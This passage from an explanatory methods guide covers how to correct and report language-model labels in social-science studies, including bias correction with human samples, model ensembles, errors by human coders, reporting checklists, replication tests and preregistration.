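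Correction also makes it harder to search for a favourable configuration, because every model and prompt then yields an estimate of the same quantity. But with a small human sample, corrected estimates from 20 configurations would still differ by chance, and a researcher could report the most convenient one.

### Baumann and colleagues' test of 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues tested remedies on the hypotheses for which uncorrected labels had led to wrong conclusions 31% to 50% of the time. They chose texts for human labelling at random, by low model confidence, or with a program that predicted the model's mistakes. They then used the human labels on their own, mixed them with model labels for the remaining texts, or combined the two with a statistical correction. For the two approaches that used model labels, they compared three ways of choosing the model, which made 21 remedies in all.

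With 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was about 10%. Mixing human and model labels without correction gave rates of 30% to 40%, because 100 human labels among thousands of model labels leave most of the mistakes in place. Confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to about the intended 5%. But corrections missed real effects more often than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points.

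Much of that loss comes from having few human labels. The table shows how often a study would find a significant difference between the two parties when the true difference is 10 points and model A labels 5,000 statements per party.

| Human labels, half from each party | Human labels alone | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 31% |
| 500 | 74% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 99% |

Model A's uncorrected labels would show a significant difference between the parties nearly every time. But they would also show one about 64% of the time if both parties had a true share of 20%. The uncorrected labels therefore gave no good reason to believe in some of the effects that a correction "misses."

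In this example the corrected estimate always does better than the human labels alone, but Baumann and colleagues found the opposite on average. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%, lower than with any remedy that used a model. Human labels alone also gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects. When people could label only very few texts, adding labels from a strong model reduced the risk.

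*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compares design-based supervised learning, prediction-powered inference and human labels alone by how close their coefficients come to those from the full set of human labels. Design-based supervised learning came closest in almost every comparison, except when people had labelled nearly all the texts. It also produced some anomalous estimates, possibly because dividing by selection probabilities can make results unstable. The comparison covered 16 combinations of dataset and model, according to *LUCID* (2026), which applies the same correction to AI graders' ratings of reasoning steps.

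Two features of the test by Baumann and colleagues may explain the conflict. They counted whether a result crossed the significance threshold, not how far the estimate was from the human one. They also included datasets in which the human sample made up as much as 70% of the texts. A sample that large nearly reproduces the full human result, so model labels add little. The case for correction is stronger when a researcher has tens of thousands of texts and can afford a few hundred human labels, and when the differences between the model's labels and the human labels vary less than the human labels do.

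Choosing a model by its performance on the human sample reduced the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

### Combining models before the correction

Researchers who correct their estimates with human labels must still choose a model, and a poor choice widens the confidence interval. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call this a "precision lottery" and propose combining several models before applying the correction. They tested this on three datasets that people had labelled in full.

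| Texts | Main comparison | Estimates from uncorrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets by US legislators | Incivility of Republicans and Democrats | Wrong sign with all ten configurations of generative models |
| Articles that may convey a political threat | Change in the share of threats over time | Right sign, but some models overstated or understated the change |
| Political adverts | Negative adverts by incumbents and challengers | Best models close to the human result, others too high |

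In the first dataset, human labels showed less incivility in Republicans' tweets. All ten model configurations showed more, and eight of these differences were statistically significant. The five best configurations all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, about 10% of the total, so a vote among them could not have corrected those labels. RoBERTa, the smaller model that researchers train on their own labelled texts, labelled 182 of those tweets correctly and gave a coefficient close to the one from human labels.

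Design-based supervised learning brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the human result. That included GPT-5.5 mini without examples in the prompt, which had mislabelled 48% of the tweets. The intervals differed a good deal, though. These are the widths when people had labelled 10% of the tweets:

| Estimate | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Corrected, worst model | 0.46 |
| Corrected, best model | 0.30 |
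| Human-labelled tweets alone | 0.25 |
| Corrected, ensemble of three models | About 0.23 |

The ensemble is a logistic regression that predicts the human label from the labels of three open-weight models (Gemma, Llama and Mistral), a method called stacking. The regression can give little weight to a model whose labels don't help predict the human label. The correction then uses the predicted probability in place of a single model's label. The ensemble also gave narrower intervals than the best single model on the other two datasets, but by smaller margins.

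On the tweets, the ensemble recovered the precision that correction with a single model had lost, but Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe the ensemble's interval as indistinguishable from the one from the human-labelled tweets alone. The three models therefore added almost no information about the difference between the parties. A tuned weight like the one in *PPI++* should also prevent most of the loss of precision, even with the worst model.

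The test favoured the ensemble in one respect. The regression that combined the models was fitted to human labels for half of the dataset, or more than 1,400 tweets, while the 10% budget allowed only about 145 labelled tweets for the correction. In practice a researcher would use the same small sample for both steps, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend. The regression has few coefficients, so it may lose little from the smaller sample, but this comparison doesn't measure that loss.

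One suggestion for researchers who can label more texts is to train RoBERTa on the human labels, apply it to the whole collection and use the same labels for the correction. The prediction for each labelled text needs to come from a version of RoBERTa that was not trained on that text's label. With a generative model, people had to label 18.8% of the texts on average to match the precision that RoBERTa gave with 10%. RoBERTa had an advantage similar to the ensemble's, because it had already been trained on about 90% of each dataset's human labels.

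### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections move the estimate towards the result the human coders would have reached if they had labelled every text. If the coders make consistent errors, the corrected estimate is wrong too. Egami and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. The test by Baumann and colleagues can't show how much this matters, because they treated the human labels as correct.

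Suppose coders can see which party made each statement, and they read 5% of party B's harmless remarks as attacks because they dislike the party. The share of party B's statements that they label as attacks is then 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 24%, and the corrected difference between the parties is 6 points instead of 10. More human labels would narrow the interval around 6 but would not remove the error. Hiding the party from the coders removes the most obvious cause, although the wording of a statement may still reveal the party.

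Strictness also varies between coders. The usual formula leaves out this variation, so the interval of ± 2.9 points in the first example assumes that any other coder would have given the same labels. If the shares that different coders would report have a standard deviation of 3 points, allowing for the choice of a single coder widens the interval to ± 6.6 points. With four coders each labeling a random quarter of the 500 texts, it would be ± 4.1 points. Having two coders label some of the same texts would show how much coders differ.

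*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) presents a method that does not treat any set of labels as the truth. It needs at least three imperfect sets, which can come from people, language models or both. Three yes-or-no labels can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these combinations give seven independent figures. There are also seven unknowns: the true share, plus the sensitivity and specificity of each source. The researcher can solve for all seven if the sources err independently and are better than chance.

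Complete independence is implausible for language models. Kohli's nine models, for example, provided only about two effective votes. Egami and Shin relax the assumption by requiring independence only among texts with the same measured features, such as length, difficulty or a numerical summary of their content. If all the models struggle with long texts, the method can account for that. If they all misread a kind of sarcasm that the features don't capture, the method will count their shared mistake as correct. A fourth source gives 15 figures for estimating nine unknowns, and the extra figures can be used to test the assumption. The method suits studies that can't obtain reliable human labels, but its estimates depend on an assumption about the models' errors instead of on the accuracy of human labels.

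For many concepts, the codebook affects human labels more than individual coders' mistakes do. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement between human coders more than doubled. Two studies that use different vendors and correct their estimates can still disagree if one team counts dry remarks as attacks and the other doesn't. If the teams exchanged a few hundred texts and labelled them under both codebooks, they would see how much of the difference comes from the definitions.

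## What a study should report and what a replication should test

Many published studies leave out details that another team would need to check the results. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and shared their code or data. Only five of those shared enough for anyone to rerun the study, and none of the five reruns fully reproduced the original results.

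### The current standards

Several groups have written reporting standards. Coqueret and colleagues propose one for economics articles and their replication packages, the files that authors deposit so that others can rerun an analysis. They also advise the data editors who check these packages for journals. Coqueret and colleagues identify four causes of variation, and sampling is only one of them, so a study needs to report more than the temperature.

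Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) present GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist for psychology and the social sciences, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They started with 29 candidate items and kept those that more than two-thirds of 80 experts voted to include. Baltes and colleagues separate requirements from recommendations, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera list what political scientists should disclose.

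| Item | GUIDE-LLM | Baltes and colleagues | Timoneda and Vallejo Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version and date | Included | Required | Included |
| Host | Type of access (interface, website or local) | Recommended | Any outside service used |
| Sampling settings | Relevant settings | Required if the researcher set them, recommended for defaults | Relevant settings |
| Final prompt | Included | Required | Included |
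| Prompts tried and discarded | Not included | Recommended | Summary |
| Raw responses | Optional | Recommended | Whether they are available |
| Rule that turns output into labels | Included | Required | Output format and code |
| Human validation | Included | Recommended | Codebook and labelled texts |

Reporting raw responses is optional in GUIDE-LLM because the item on conversation transcripts fell one vote short, with 53 of 80 votes (66.2%) when it needed 54. The item on comparison with other models received 48.8%. Several experts told Feuerriegel and colleagues that they had voted against items that apply only to some kinds of study, even if they considered them important. Both of these items apply to nearly every study that uses model labels as data, so such studies have good reason to include them.

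### What can go wrong without each item

The version and date show which model was used. Some model names don't identify a version, which leaves the date as the only evidence. Baltes and colleagues also recommend reporting the system fingerprint, although nobody can use it to request an old set-up. For an open-weight model, a checksum (a short code calculated from the file) lets a second team confirm that it has the same file.

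Researchers should name the host, because a second team may otherwise use a company that runs the model at lower precision or ignores the temperature. Higton and colleagues recommend reporting the fullest metadata available. Researchers should also report the settings they left at their defaults, because hosts can change those defaults. If a model doesn't accept a temperature, researchers should mention this, since a reader can't otherwise tell whether the temperature was left out by mistake.

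The rule that turns output into labels matters most when responses are unusable. Suppose a model refuses to label 40 of the most hostile statements, and the software counts refusals as "other". The study then understates how often politicians attack each other, and readers could find the refusals in the raw responses but not in a file of final labels. If a study repeats its runs, it can report separate agreement rates for responses and labels, as *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* does, to show whether the labels changed or only the wording.

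Discarded prompts matter even if the researcher never looked at the main result while choosing. Suppose 20 prompts are all 85% accurate, and the researcher tests each on the same 200 texts. If the prompts make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 90% by luck. Related mistakes would reduce this gain, but the top score would still tend to be too high. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of texts and measuring its accuracy on another.

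If a study doesn't give the number of runs, readers can't tell whether it reports its only run or one chosen from ten. *SafeLLM4SE (2026)*, a standard for evaluating software engineering tools, requires a confidence interval for each estimate and a measure of stability, such as the standard deviation. A study needs both, because a confidence interval based on the sample of texts usually leaves out variation between runs.

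A study should report how many texts people labelled to validate the model and how the researcher chose those texts. It should also report the model's sensitivity and specificity for each group in the comparison, because a single accuracy figure can hide errors that bias the estimated difference between groups.

### What journals and publishers require

GUIDE-LLM was published in Nature Human Behaviour, but under its instructions, reporting every item is not "a prescriptive requirement". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computer science research, does require disclosure. According to Baltes and colleagues, its 2026 authorship policy requires authors who used AI to carry out the research, not just to help with the writing, to explain this in their methods section. Authors must also report AI-generated datasets that support their conclusions, which would seem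 to include labels produced by a model. These requirements concern whether and how researchers used AI, so an author could probably meet them without naming the host or the default settings.

Leading political science journals have general rules on sharing data and code. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera consider these rules a minimum and say gaps in reporting remain, especially in work with language models.

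Reviewers can ask for missing details even where a journal has no specific rule. Baltes and colleagues advise them to treat a missing version or setting as a minor revision unless the omission hides a deeper problem. But authors can't supply the host's name or the raw responses months later if nobody saved them during labelling. GUIDE-LLM's instructions therefore recommend filling in the checklist during the study.

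### Three tests of a published result

A second team can recompute the result from the archived labels, relabel the texts with the same configuration, or relabel them with another vendor's model.

| Test | Success shows | Failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing from archived labels | The reported figures follow from the labels and code | A coding mistake, a missing file or an undocumented step |
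| Relabelling with the same configuration | The result did not depend on one unusual run | An update, a different host, an unreported setting or a selectively reported run |
| Relabelling with another vendor's model | The result does not depend on one vendor's model | Errors by either model, or an unclear definition |

#### Recomputing the result

Recomputation should give the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences, because it doesn't involve a language model. It also needs little computing power. *Replication data for legislators talk less about the future* contains everything needed to repeat a study of parliamentary speeches, including the training of a language model. Training needs a lot of computing power, so the package also includes the finished datasets, which let other researchers rerun only the statistical models.

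If a study archives its raw responses as well as its labels, a second team can also check how the software turned responses into labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that files on sites such as GitHub can change or disappear, and recommend depositing a dated version with a permanent identifier.

A successful recomputation provides no evidence that the labels are correct, or that the model would return them again.

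#### Relabelling with the same configuration

This test is possible only while the model is available. The second team should run the configuration several times and compare the labels with the archived ones text by text. If its runs differ from each other as much as they differ from the original, ordinary variation is enough to explain the difference. If its runs agree with each other but not with the original, something has probably changed, or the original report left something out.

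If the relabelled result matches the original, the original was not simply a lucky run. The configuration may still have been one of many that the researchers tried. Any systematic error will also recur, so a biased estimate can pass this test every time.

#### Relabelling with another vendor's model

In *Replication Data for "Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes"*, Weidmann found that models' ratings of countries' level of democracy mostly agreed with experts' ratings. Where they differed, some models were consistently too pessimistic and others too generous. A replication that reran one of these models would have reproduced its bias, but one that used a different model could have exposed it.

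If the two models give different results, the test alone can't show which is right, since the replacement may be worse at the task. If the results agree, both models may be making the same mistake. Human labels help in both cases, because the second team can correct both estimates against the same labeled sample and see whether the difference remains.

The three tests are best done in this order, because a comparison with new labels has no reliable baseline if the published figures don't follow from the archived labels.

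### Whether matching the distribution is enough

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera judge a replication by whether its average result falls within a set margin, such as two standard deviations. They set similar margins for the spread of the results, the share of texts that change labels and the regression coefficients. A second team using a closed model can meet this standard, but it would be unreasonable to expect an exact match.

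One objection to this rule is that it makes less stable studies easier to replicate. Suppose a study finds that party A attacks its opponents more often than party B does, by an average of 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. Any replication between −1 and 11 points would pass, even one in which party B attacks more often. For a more careful study with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a replication would have to come within 0.8 points of the original result. The margin for spread doesn't solve this, because the second team's results may be just as unstable.

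When results are very stable, a replication can fail over a trivial difference. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 for three runs of Gemma 4 on political adverts. The standard deviation is about 0.001, so a replication on different hardware could fail because its F1 was 0.003 lower, which would rarely matter in practice. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread well. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between half and six times this estimate. With 20 runs, the range would be about 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate.

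The rule also does not separate whether anything has changed from whether the change matters. Suppose each team makes 20 runs with a standard deviation of 0.4, and their averages are 5.0 and 5.7 points. The replication passes because 0.7 is less than 0.8. Yet the difference between the averages has a standard error of only 0.13, so a gap of 0.7 is strong evidence that something changed.

*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history (2026)* proposes a simpler rule, under which a replicated coefficient may differ from the published one by no more than, for example, 1%, though editors could choose a lower limit. It argues that small technical differences should affect only the later decimal places, and that larger changes show the analysis itself is unstable.

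A limit of 1% is strict for small studies. With 1,000 statements from each party, changing one label moves the difference between the parties by 0.1 percentage points. If the published difference is 5 points, that is a 2% change, and the study would fail. With 100,000 statements from each party, the study would still pass after a net change of 50 labels. When the published coefficient is close to zero, even a trivial change can exceed the limit.

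It would be better to base the margin on the research question. If a difference of less than 2 points between the parties would be politically unimportant, a replication could count as successful when it finds a difference that is within 2 points of the original and still above 2 points. A study whose own runs often fall outside that range would then count as unstable, even if another team matched its distribution closely. The authors should decide what size of difference matters before they see the results.

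### An example of a completed record

The record below describes an invented study of whether party A attacks its opponents more often than party B does. The model, Heron 4, is also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Texts | 10,000 statements from debates in 2024, 5,000 per party, sent in random order |
| Model and version | Heron 4, "heron-4-2026-05-12", closed |
| Host and access | The vendor's own interface; one request per statement; no memory between requests |
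| Dates of labelling | 3–9 September 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature 0 and seed 11, both set; top-p 1, default; reasoning off; limit of 50 output tokens |
| System fingerprint | The same in every response |
| Prompt | Full text and codebook archived; no examples |
| Prompts tried | Six, on 200 separate statements; accuracy from 79% to 90%; the most accurate was kept |
| Runs | Three; the differences between the parties were 5.0, 4.9 and 5.1 points; the first run is the main one |
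| From output to label | Label field of a JSON record; one retry if invalid; 12 statements still had no label and were left out |
| Human labels | 800 random statements, 400 per party; two coders who did not know the party; a third settled disagreements |
| Model's errors, party A | Found 96 of 120 attacks; wrongly labelled 28 of 280 other statements |
| Model's errors, party B | Found 72 of 80 attacks; wrongly labelled 32 of 320 other statements |
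| Result | Uncorrected difference 5.0 points; corrected difference 10.0 points, 95% interval ± 5.0 |
| Replication margin | For the same configuration, an uncorrected difference within 1 point |
| Advance plan | Deposited on 28 August 2026; one departure, three runs instead of the planned five |
| Archive | Raw responses, labels, human labels and code, with a permanent identifier |

The record would fit on a page or two, and most of it comes directly from the code. The entries on errors are the most useful because they show that the model missed a fifth of party A's attacks but only a tenth of party B's, which is why the corrected difference is twice the uncorrected one. Readers couldn't learn this from the overall accuracy of 88.5% alone.

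### Linking two studies through shared texts

Suppose a second team studies debates from 2026 with another vendor's model. The model labels 37.5% of party A's statements and 26% of party B's as attacks, a difference of 11.5 points. The first study's uncorrected difference was 5 points, so a reader might conclude that the gap had more than doubled in two years.

The second team can check this by running its model on the first study's 800 human-labelled statements.

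| Labels for the same 800 statements | Attacks, party A | Attacks, party B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 120 of 400 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 points |
| First team's model | 124 of 400 (31%) | 104 of 400 (26%) | 5 points |
| Second team's model | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 104 of 400 (26%) | 11.5 points |

On identical statements, the second model gives a difference 6.5 points larger than the first. The apparent change between 2024 and 2026 is also 6.5 points, so the switch of models is enough to explain it. Subtracting the second model's error of 1.5 points gives a corrected difference of 10 points for 2026, the same as for 2024. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the comparison could easily miss a real change of two or three points.

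This subtraction works here because the shares of attacks are the same in both years. If party A had become more hostile, the model would have missed more attacks and mislabelled fewer harmless statements. The second team should then use the model's sensitivity and specificity to estimate the true share. On the shared statements, its model found 108 of party A's 120 attacks and wrongly labelled 42 of the other 280 statements as attacks, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.85. If it labelled 45% of the party's 2026 statements as attacks, the estimated true share would be (0.45 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 40%. Subtracting the 7.5-point overestimate from the shared sample would instead give 37.5%.

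Both calculations assume that the model makes the same kinds of mistakes on the 2026 debates as on the older ones. The second team can test this by having people label some of the new statements using the first study's codebook. If the error rates differ, the team needs a larger human sample from 2026.

A shared sample can also lose its value over time. Once the statements and their human labels are public, a vendor may include them in the training data of a later model. That model could then do better on the shared sample than on new texts, and its corrected estimate would be wrong. GUIDE-LLM has an optional item on this risk. The first team could reduce the risk by publishing half the human labels and giving the rest only to researchers who ask.

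### Registering the configuration in advance

Researchers can register a study by depositing a dated plan before they produce the data. For a labelling study, the plan could be the record above with the results left blank. It would fix the model, prompt, settings, number of runs, output rule, human sample and main estimate.

The case for preregistration is that researchers can easily try another configuration. Camuffo and colleagues warn that researchers could test many prompts until they get the result they want, although they know of no retraction or major correction in strategy research caused by unreliable model labels. Feuerriegel and colleagues suggest that preregistration may be needed because researchers can influence both the data and the analysis through prompts and settings.

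A registered plan does not have to rule out every change. Feuerriegel and colleagues registered their own project, then added 12 experts in the second round to make the panel more diverse. They reported this departure from the plan, so readers can judge whether it mattered. A labelling study's plan could allow for prompt development on separate texts and state which model the study will use if the vendor withdraws the first choice.

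An important weakness of registration is that nobody can verify that a team did not try 20 configurations before registering one, because labelling a few thousand texts may take only hours and cost a few dollars. Collecting the human labels after registration makes such selection much less useful, because the corrected estimate then depends on labels that did not exist when the team chose its configuration. The team should draw the sample at random, and the coders should not see the model's labels.

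Writing the plan takes a small team much less time than labelling by hand. If each statement takes a minute, two coders who each label the same 800 statements need about 27 hours in total. A plan that also required several models, many prompts and dozens of samples per text could be too expensive, and might discourage small teams from registering. If a journal reviews the plan before the study begins, the vendor may also withdraw the model before the team can use it.

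A small team could reasonably register one configuration, along with the human sample and the main estimate, and report any other configurations as additional checks. Registration is most valuable when a study has no human labels, because the choice of model and prompt can then change the result and nothing corrects for it. A registered configuration can still measure the wrong thing, so a team with time for only registration or a human sample should choose the human sample.
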